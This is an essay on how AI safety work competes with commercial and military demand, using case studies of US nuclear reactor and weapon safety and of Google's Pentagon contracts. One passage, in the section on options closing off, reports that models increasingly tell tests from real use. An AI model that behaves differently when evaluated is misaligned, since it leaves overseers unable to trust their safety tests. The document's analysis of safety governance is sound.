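# How AI Safety Work Fares Against Commercial and Military Demand

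## What safety work is and how it gains or loses ground

AI safety work is the research, testing, rule-making and advocacy meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It competes with commercial and military demand. Commercial demand comes from customers, investors and rivals who push companies to build and release products sooner. Military demand comes from armed forces and security agencies that want to obtain AI capabilities and use them freely. Safety work needs money, computing power and skilled people that companies could instead use to meet either demand.

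Much of the work happens inside frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Their safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and build filters and monitoring. They also write safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with help from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

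Governments run their own testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. University researchers study how models fail, and campaigning groups like the Future of Life Institute press for laws. What each can do depends a good deal on where they work. A company team can examine a model before release, but its employer can overrule it. Outsiders are free to object but often lack information. Developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and outside red teams struggle with limited access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other independent experts published in February 2026.

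### Misuse, malfunction and military use

People who work on AI safety may be trying to prevent different kinds of harm. Some worry about harmful use, where a person uses a working system for fraud, hacking or making weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Others work on failures of the system itself, which range from invented facts and faulty code to an AI system operating outside anyone's control. Limits on military use are a separate matter, because the user is a government acting within its own law, the system may work exactly as its makers intended, and the objection is to the purpose it serves.

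*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, treats an American lead over China as a national security interest, alongside preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under control. These aims can conflict. Gertz and Kilcrease grant that racing for the lead can make the other two lower priorities, and that pausing to resolve them could mean losing the lead.

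A company can be strict about one safety commitment and lax about another. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* described Anthropic doing both. The company had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. It was also refusing to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department had cut its use of them in response.

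### Resources, attention and influence

Safety work can gain or lose resources, attention and influence. Resources are money, computing power and staff. Attention comes from the press, voters and ministers. Influence is the power to delay, change or stop a decision. It is the hardest of the three to observe because it depends on what would have happened without the safety work. A company that postpones a release after a bad test result, for example, may have wanted the extra time for other reasons.

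Attention, resources and influence can move in different directions, as an invented example shows. A company called Corvid has ten safety testers, and its head of safety can veto a release. Its chatbot helps a teenager build a bomb, and newspapers cover the story for a month. Corvid triples the team and buys it more computing power. In the same reorganisation, it abolishes the veto and makes the head of safety one of six advisers to the product chief. Attention and resources have risen, but influence has fallen. Two years later, the press has lost interest and Corvid has cut the team to fifteen. But a new law forbids any release without an outside auditor's signature, which gives safety work more power to stop a launch than it had after the reorganisation.

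Research on the US Congress has found a similar gap between attention and influence. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether social media attention to AI shapes what Congress takes up. The study found that it did when the public was discussing AI's economic side, but not when the public was discussing ethics, even though legislators' own interest in the ethics was growing. The study covers only what reached the agenda, not what passed.

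### How demand weakens safety work

Safety teams get what is left of the budget after products are funded. Much of the evidence comes from studies of "responsible AI" staff, who review products for problems such as unfairness and breaches of privacy. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of that research, these teams are severely understaffed, and mid-level and senior leaders often steer hiring towards product and model development. Companies created more dedicated posts in 2024 and 2025, but the shortage remained. These findings rest on practitioners' own accounts, most of which are not about catastrophic risks, so they may apply only roughly to safety teams at frontier companies.

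Tight deadlines can damage safety work as much as budget cuts. In many of the same studies, model developers or product teams set the timetable, and reviewers had to fit a meaningful evaluation into the remaining time. A safety team can keep its whole budget and still lose influence if its findings arrive after the decision.

Investor pressure drives the deadlines. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers of frontier AI companies probably prioritize short-term revenue growth too much over long-term safety, and that the younger companies are under pressure to survive as well as to win, despite their high valuations. The large sums invested add to this pressure. Bego's Chatham House paper, *How a Surge in Defence and Dual-Use Technology Investment...* (2026), puts the large American cloud companies' spending on data centres and other infrastructure at over $300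 billion in 2025, and finds that investors increasingly doubt frontier AI will earn the promised returns.

Those doubts connect commercial demand to military demand. The biggest spenders on AI are already seeking government contracts and support, and Bego expects strategic rivalry to pressure governments to prop up the market. Defence funding is growing quickly in any case. By some estimates, venture-backed defence startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

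The wording of a government contract settles in advance who decides how the buyer may use a model. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use it for any legal purpose, so the supplier gives up its say over particular uses. A supplier that refuses such terms may lose the work to a rival. Within hours of the Defense Department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department to supply classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that the agreement left wide room for military use.

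Safety teams also lose people. Some practitioners told researchers that colleagues avoided responsible AI work because other work came with more resources. This makes a shortage worse, because thin staffing drives away the recruits who would have relieved it.

Safety and commercial interests also compete outside companies, through lobbying. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had for years stalled any broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Tegmark is a party to this dispute, and his claim about the race is hard to test.

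### What works in its favour

Liability is the most direct counterweight, because a safety test can save a company money if the company must pay for the harm its model does. Gertz and Kilcrease want legislators to settle in advance who is liable for what, so that the costs do not fall on the public or take years of litigation to assign. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* goes further by proposing compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, arguing that insurers would refuse to cover companies below some minimum standard. How much either proposal would change a release decision is still a guess.

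Some customers want safety for their own reasons. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who cannot easily judge a model and do not bear all the harm it does. It worries more about companies that use their best models internally, where no customer is watching. An army, however cautious a buyer, may insist that a system work reliably and still reject any restriction on what it is used for. Consumers sometimes reward restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company's refusal, though a few days of downloads is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

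Employees can also press a company in favor of safety work by resigning or threatening to, and a company that would struggle to replace them has to listen. This leverage weakens when replacements are easy to find or the people who object have already left.

Unlike all of these, law also binds a company's competitors. A company that makes a unilateral commitment is held to it whatever its competitors do, so its disadvantage grows the faster they move. A statute spreads that burden among them. Voluntary commitments can lead to law, as safety frameworks show. They began as voluntary documents and later informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Even so, most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

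Focusing events are accidents, leaks or public warnings that suddenly move a problem up the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some change policy and others do not. Birkland's definition is narrow. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal a possible harm, the harm must fall on an identifiable place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same moment.

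The record of such events is mixed. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention but seldom change the law, because each camp floods the debate with its own account of the problem. A single event is usually not enough unless experience of the problem has already built up. DeLeo and colleagues also found that COVID-19, despite the attention it got, did not fit the definition of such an event, because it came on slowly and lasted. AI harms that build up gradually may behave more like COVID-19 than like an oil spill. A formal model of a technology race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also implies that even a disaster would change little unless it altered what the racers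 stood to gain or lose.

### Policy windows, and the other kind of window

In a 1984 book on the US federal government, the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the same sort of accident changes the law in one year and does nothing in another. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop separately, and that policy changes when they come together. People have to be paying attention to a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and those in power have to have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. The short period when all three conditions hold is called a policy window.

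Attention shifts quickly from one subject to the next, but a proposal can circulate and be revised for years before specialists think it feasible, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that successful advocates therefore prepare their proposals beforehand and wait for a problem to attach them to. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. The Commons Library's summary of Kingdon for campaigners lists the usual reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Later scholars split the process into two stages, because a proposal that reaches the agenda must still survive vetoes and win enough votes across the parties before it becomes law.

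Kingdon's scheme is better at describing successes than predicting them. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited this line of work and only 334 that applied it. They also repeat an older complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently.

In arguments about AI, "the window" often means the period in which safety work can still change how the technology is built and governed. Unlike a policy window, which may open again after the next election or accident, this period might not come again.

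*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, illustrates the danger with the early internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them. The press covered it heavily and a court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses in the network's design remained. The network passed into commercial use, and by the early 2000s the chance to secure its foundations had gone.

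Growth in AI capability could itself close off options for regulation. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests a weaker basis for any rule. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone may download, so each more capable release removes the option of withdrawing that capability later. CNAS warns that a government that comes to depend on a single provider may find it too big to fail and therefore hard to regulate.

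None of this proves that a deadline exists. Bommasani and colleagues themselves point out that developers can test AI in isolation and keep more control over its deployment than the internet's builders had. They also cite seat belts and building codes, which took hold in industries that already existed. Rules that legislators write before the evidence is in may do nothing useful and then prove hard to remove. But more capable AI systems can cause more visible accidents, which may open a policy window just as the chance to change the technology is running out.

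### Choice of cases

The American nuclear programmes come first because enough time has passed to see how they turned out, and because people in AI policy already use them as a comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and concluded that the comparison is useful, especially for cautionary examples, even where the technologies differ a great deal. One difference that bears directly on demand is that nuclear technology began as a government project and private companies came in later, whereas private companies have led AI from early on.

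The AI cases run from 2018 to 2026. Each centers on a dated decision, such as a contract, a broken promise or a vote, where safety work and demand conflicted. Bommasani and colleagues similarly chose historical examples from moments when regulation could have changed the outcome.

This way of choosing cases favours public conflicts, because they leave letters, leaks and court filings. A tester who persuades a product manager to hold back a feature for a week leaves almost no record, and nor does one who decides it is not worth asking. The cases therefore over-represent open conflict, large American companies and people who resigned, at the expense of people who stayed and compromised. It is hard to tell whether the quiet cases would make safety work look stronger or weaker. The studies of responsible AI staff suggest they would make it look weaker, although people with a grievance may be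 more willing to talk to researchers.

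## Nuclear reactor and weapon safety in the United States, 1954 to 1990

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, helping private companies build a nuclear power industry, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these duties proved incompatible, and that the AEC lost public trust because it put making weapons and promoting nuclear power ahead of regulation. Walker and Wellock wrote as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, so their conclusion is close to an official one.

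### Promoting and regulating reactors

Pressure to promote nuclear power came from the government before it came from the market. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win a "nuclear power race", and with it the loyalty of countries short of energy. American utilities were reluctant to build plants because they were expensive and might have accidents. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth. Libby and his colleagues did care about safety, if only because a bad accident could set the industry back by years, but they wanted rules that would not deter investors.

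The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear plants in two stages. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could leave some technical questions open until it applied for an operating licence, by which time it had already paid for the plant. In 1956 the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit to build a breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. It did so despite the reservations of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

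Commercial demand grew quickly after 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant, Oyster Creek, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on the deal. Westinghouse copied the offer, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts, but orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to thirty-one in 1967. Utilities had experience with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less, but many of those they now ordered were between 800 and 1,100. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months, and one utility executive complained that the process was like the Spanish Inquisition.

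### Milton Shaw and the LOFT reactor

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core. Experts at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) trusted the containment building of a small plant to hold any radioactive material that escaped the reactor. In 1966 the advisory committee warned that a molten core in one of the new large plants might break through the containment building. An AEC task force agreed in October 1967 that this could happen if the emergency cooling system failed. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything near full scale.

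The AEC already had a plan to test it. In 1963 its contractor in Idaho, Phillips, had begun a $19.4 million project called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). According to *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's history of itself, Phillips planned to build a 50-megawatt reactor with ordinary commercial parts and then wreck it. Operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water and measure what escaped from the melting fuel. They expected to do this in the winter of 1968.

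Milton Shaw became head of the AEC's reactor development division in late 1964. He had been an aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the nuclear navy, and like him, believed in preventing accidents through strict standards and backup equipment. Shaw was unimpressed by the Idaho site. At another new reactor there, workers had ruined a coolant pipe by over-pressurising it, which caused a year's delay and cost millions of dollars, and had then installed the drive units for all sixteen control cylinders backwards. When LOFT was about a tenth complete, Shaw stopped it so that the team could "regroup and do the job right". The new standards were so demanding that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. Construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970.

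Shaw also doubted the point of the experiment. He reasoned that if engineers could make emergency cooling reliable enough, the core would never melt, and studying how it melted was a waste of money. The AEC's regulators wanted the data but had no research budget. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC moved money from LOFT and other water-reactor safety research to the breeder, despite complaints from the regulators and the advisory committee. It also held back LOFT funds that Congress had appropriated. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal", and in the mid-1970s the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, still described it as the nation's highest-priority energy programme.

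The breeder was only one cause of the delay. Manufacturers had changed the metal that encased their fuel, which forced Phillips to redo its safety studies in 1965. Some of the AEC's regulators doubted that they could learn much about large reactors from a small one. Walker and Wellock also blame weak management. Meanwhile, the AEC kept licensing large plants without the evidence it had planned to have. LOFT did not run its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core until December 1978, about ten years late.

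### The cooling tests and the hearings

While they waited for LOFT, the Idaho engineers experimented on Semiscale, a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. Between November 1970 and March 1971 they let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

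The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water followed different channels, so the tests could not prove that a real plant would fail. But they contradicted the methods engineers used to predict such accidents, and the AEC had little other evidence besides those predictions.

The news came at a bad time for the AEC, because utilities facing power shortages wanted faster licences and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld information from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. But it also took the problem seriously. Seaborg called the White House budget office to plead for more water-reactor safety money, which he had never done before, and in June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling that took effect at once. Within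 months, a small research team's experiment on a nine-inch core had led to rules that would force some plants to run at lower power.

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, defended the rules, saying that nobody could guarantee absolute safety but he was confident the systems would work. The regulatory staff argued that critics had exaggerated the problem and that the staff's assumptions were already cautious. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group founded in 1969, called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC decided to hold one public hearing to settle the matter for every plant.

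The hearing opened in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed with each other on the record. Relations inside the agency were so bad that scientists in Idaho would meet Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, only in secret, on a back street at night. The final rules made small but important changes to the interim ones. The interim rules came five years after the advisory committee's 1966 warning, and the final rules about seven years after it. The Semiscale results started the process, and publicity kept the AEC from ending it quickly.

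In 1973, during this dispute, the Nixon administration forced out Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Weinberg had been promoting nuclear power to Congress since 1945. In his memoir *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. There was also a dispute over reactor design. Oak Ridge was developing a reactor fuelled with molten salt, while Shaw, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, had narrowed the civilian programme to a single design, the breeder cooled by liquid metal. Because of this second dispute, and because the memoir gives only Weinberg's side, it is hard to say how much the safety dispute contributed to his removal.

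According to Idaho National Laboratory, Dixy Lee Ray became the AEC's chair in 1973 and moved safety research into a new division outside Shaw's control, and Shaw then left the agency.

The AEC still both promoted and regulated nuclear power. People had suggested separating the two roles soon after the 1954 law passed, and by the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg in 1971, told industry executives that the AEC would no longer fight their political battles. The oil embargo of 1973–74 finally led Nixon to ask Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably faster. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 with safety as its main duty and no reactor programme to protect. Safety advocates had waited twenty years for an independent regulator, and they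 got one partly because the government wanted more reactors sooner.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the core. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators could not tell from their instruments what was happening. They cut the cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Over the next two decades, researchers found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

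The outcome partly supported the officials who had said that the safety systems would protect the public. It also embarrassed nearly everyone in the earlier dispute, because they had mostly argued about a large pipe breaking, while this accident began with a minor mechanical fault that people made worse. LOFT's planners had also designed their original test around a large break, so finishing it on time might not have helped. Other plants had already had similar malfunctions, but nobody had put the reports together and passed them on.

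Three Mile Island was a focusing event in Birkland's strict sense, and the NRC responded quickly, using powers it already had before the accident. It suspended new operating licences until February 1980. It also set tougher requirements for training operators, stationed at least two of its inspectors at every site, paid for research on small failures, and opened an office to study what went wrong at working plants.

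A new NRC rule required utilities to prepare evacuation plans with state and local officials. This allowed officials to obstruct a plant by refusing to take part, which the NRC had not wanted. New York did so at Shoreham on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate the finished plant. When Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire, the NRC changed the rule in 1988 so that it could accept a utility's own plan, and then licensed the reactor.

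Utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the mid-1980s, but they completed many they had already started. The NRC issued a full-power licence in August 1980 and more than forty others over the following nine years. The Three Mile Island accident changed the operating terms of plants already under construction far more often than it stopped them from opening.

### Weapons that must always work and never explode by accident

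Nuclear weapons had no commercial market, but the armed forces demanded weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use. Designers also had to make sure the weapons would never explode at any other time. These aims conflict, because a safety device adds weight and is one more thing that can fail. In the 1960s, a safety mechanism on the W47, a submarine warhead, worked so badly that the designers had almost no confidence the weapon would explode, and the Navy had to replace every one. Officers who distrusted safety improvements could point to failures like this one.

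The risk of accidents became obvious when bombers began flying with nuclear weapons on constant alert. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that only a single switch, which stayed in the off position, prevented a full nuclear explosion in one of them. According to Charlie Burks, a former weapons engineer, switches of this kind had operated accidentally thirty-some other times. Crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968 set off the conventional explosives in several bombs and scattered plutonium. The United States stopped flying bombers on airborne alert in 1968.

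That year the Pentagon also limited the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each weapon in an accident. Earlier requirements had often used the figure "one in a million" without specifying what it applied to. Bill Stevens was the first head of nuclear safety at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. He saw that if the figure applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the chance of an accidental explosion somewhere was about one in a hundred.

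By 1972 Sandia had a design that could meet the new limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains how it works. The engineers enclose the parts that fire the weapon behind barriers, and power can get in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded input from the operator. The other closes when it senses the motion of the weapon's proper flight. Tests indicated that stray energy in an accident would get past a strong link less than one time in a thousand, so the chance of it getting past both is

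1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

provided that the two do not fail for the same reason. The engineers also added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that breaks in a fire before the strong links give way. The committee's experts called the system relatively simple and inexpensive.

### Robert Peurifoy and the Fowler letter

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. After reading the accident reports, many of which he had not been cleared to see before, he decided that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required the new system in every new design and asked his superior, Glenn Fowler, to press for changes to the weapons already in service. Sandia's other managers were mostly unenthusiastic. They said that a refit would imply that the laboratory's earlier work had been faulty, that new weapons would replace the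 old ones anyway, and that the money would come out of research.

Fowler wrote to the AEC in November 1974. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) includes a copy of the letter. Fowler explained that designers had assumed most aircraft-delivered weapons would sit in storage, but the Air Force had been keeping many of them on alert since the early 1960s. Every type in the stockpile fell short of the safety standards of the time. In a fire, plastic could char and solder could melt, which might let electricity bypass the safety devices. Fowler recommended refitting, replacing or retiring the weapons over the next decade. Peurifoy later wrote that "fireworks erupted" in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny that they knew about the problem.

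The engineers then spent years trying to persuade people. Stan Spray, who ran Sandia's independent safety testing, showed burnt circuit boards to more than 5,000 officers and officials between 1975 and 1990. Peurifoy and Stevens refused to approve new weapons that lacked the devices. Supporters of a refit also learned to argue in military terms. A planning paper from April 1975 noted that accidents had already ended the airborne alert, and warned that failing to fix known problems could bring further limits on the nuclear force.

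New weapons became safer fairly soon, and the first bomb with safety devices called strong and weak links entered service in 1977. Refitting older weapons required factory space that was also needed for new ones, and a 1978 Energy Department study spread its proposed refits over eleven years because of the plants' expected workload. In March 1979 James Wade, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, replied that the Defense Department strongly supported better safety, but he gave first priority to putting modern features into new weapons. He endorsed refits for several older weapons, beginning between 1981 and 1983. He deferred any change to the SRAM, a nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases, until the Air Force had finished its studies.

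Wade's policy made some sense if replacements were on their way, but they were repeatedly delayed or still under study while the SRAM stayed on the bombers. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that engineers had identified the technical means in 1973 but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984.

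The safety reviewers were also in a weak position. The military service that would use a weapon chaired both groups that checked it, and most of their members reported to that service. In 1989 the government created a higher committee to raise safety concerns. A one-star admiral chaired it, though some of its members were two-star officers. The committee's experts called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The top nuclear weapons post in the Energy Department, which was supposed to balance the military's wishes, had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990.

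Several events between 1988 and 1990 finally led to the decision. Peurifoy helped to recruit Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, to lead a safety review, and in 1988 Moe's panel reported that attention to safety had waned. The next spring Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy got thirty minutes with him. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary, James Watkins. In 1990 *The Washington Post* published a series of articles for which Peurifoy was a key source. That June, fifteen and a half years after the Fowler letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM off the alert bombers.

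Meanwhile, the House Armed Services Committee had asked Drell and two other physicists to examine the whole stockpile. The Drell panel reported in December 1990. At the start of that year, only 52 per cent of the weapons had the modern electrical safety system. The panel recommended fitting it to all of them and creating independent teams that could take safety disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that in a dispute someone would have to show that the weapon was safe.

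Persistence alone probably did not get the missiles taken off alert. The Cold War was ending, which made the decision easier. Three-dimensional models of explosions, run on faster computers, had also shown that some warheads were riskier than their designers had believed. The SRAM's faults had been on file since 1974, yet officials could act quickly when they wanted to. The Drell panel praised how quickly the government modified nuclear artillery shells after discovering a serious fault in them.

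### The W88 warhead

The conflict between safety and military performance was easy to measure in the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. A nuclear warhead uses conventional explosive to compress its plutonium. By the late 1970s designers could choose an "insensitive" explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. Ordinary explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs about 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be bigger and heavier.

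The Navy wanted each missile to carry eight W88 warheads as far as possible. According to the Drell panel, using the safer explosive would have meant modestly reducing the power of each warhead, giving up perhaps 10 per cent of the missile's range, or carrying one fewer warhead. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive. They judged the safety benefit of the safer one close to insignificant, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places and then took them to sea.

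The missile's layout made the choice more serious. The warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can itself detonate. If somebody dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and set off the warheads' explosive. A safer propellant for that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The Navy could also have fitted the warheads after putting the missile into its tube, which would have removed this danger.

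In May 1990, Cheney defended the W88 as a safe weapon "when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990). No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. A British minister told Parliament that all three members of the Drell panel had testified that the American stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). The panel credited the safety record to both care and luck, which seems fair, since two decades without a disaster cannot establish that the odds of one are as low as one in a million.

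The panel wanted the government to use a pause in production to decide whether to redesign the missile, but it did not call for scrapping the W88. It noted that an arms treaty might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and that a safer version with a lighter load could fly farther than the existing missile. The W88 stayed in service with its ordinary explosive.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

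The government owned the weapons, so once Cheney was convinced, he could order the SRAM off the aircraft. If an AI researcher convinces a defence secretary, the government is only a customer, so the company still decides how to build its model. State ownership also had a drawback, because the government controlled the reviewers and could keep the evidence secret.

The reactor business looks more like AI than the weapons program does. Two companies sold reactors at a loss to win a market, reactors grew in size faster than anyone could test them, and the regulator could not hire fast enough. But the government paid for much of the safety research, and no utility could start up a plant without the government's permission.

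Speed is a bigger difference. Oyster Creek took six years from order to operation. Even at that pace, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors before Oyster Creek had started, though the agency still had time to change the rules for plants under construction. AI companies release new models within months, so a delay like the one over the SRAM would outlast many generations of models. The quick turnover could also help, since Wade's policy of fixing new products first works much better when the old ones soon disappear. Open-weight models would be an exception.

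Large nuclear accidents were also easier to see than AI failures. Three Mile Island was national news within days, and nobody could hide a crashed bomber in a Spanish village. Smaller weapons accidents often stayed secret, even from the people who designed the weapons. AI failures can also be hard to notice, because the harm may be spread thinly over many users and leave no visible damage.

Sandia's engineers could also define "safe enough" and calculate whether a design met that standard, whereas AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the strong-link calculation. Spray could show a general a burnt circuit board, but an AI tester usually has a transcript, and a sceptic can reply that the model would have behaved differently outside the test.

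## Google and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google can turn down military work, whereas Sandia existed to build weapons and its engineers could only argue about how to build them. In 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to give up one Pentagon contract, but in April 2026 they failed to stop a much broader one.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video as part of choosing targets. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and at least twelve resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Management resisted at first, then let the contract lapse in March 2019. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, so Google lost little revenue by giving it up.

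Google also gave the protesters a written rule, a set of AI Principles that excluded weapons (technologies whose main purpose is to injure people) and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, made its own pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the 2014 sale agreement already barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, collected these promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay about their failure.

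Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Maven, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with several years of funding. The Next Web says Palantir's Maven "investment" has grown to $13 billion, but does not explain what the figure counts or where it comes from. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the military has used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude model. The 2018 protest changed who built the system and made Google wary of defence work for some years, but nothing suggests that it made AI targeting slower or more careful.

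### Google's return to defence work

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It was already selling cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon signed in 2021. The deal barred both companies from denying service to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

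Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME, which saw the letter, described a dispute between DeepMind and Google's Cloud division. DeepMind had promised to stay out of military technology, but Cloud sold Google's services, including AI developed at DeepMind, to governments and armed forces. The signatories argued that these sales broke Google's own AI rules.

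In February 2025 Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote a blog post that gave the reason as "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later told an interviewer that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner points out that this is hard to reconcile with the deletion. The change also weakened later protests, because employees could no longer accuse management of breaking a published rule, as they could in 2024, and by 2026 first had to argue that Google should have one.

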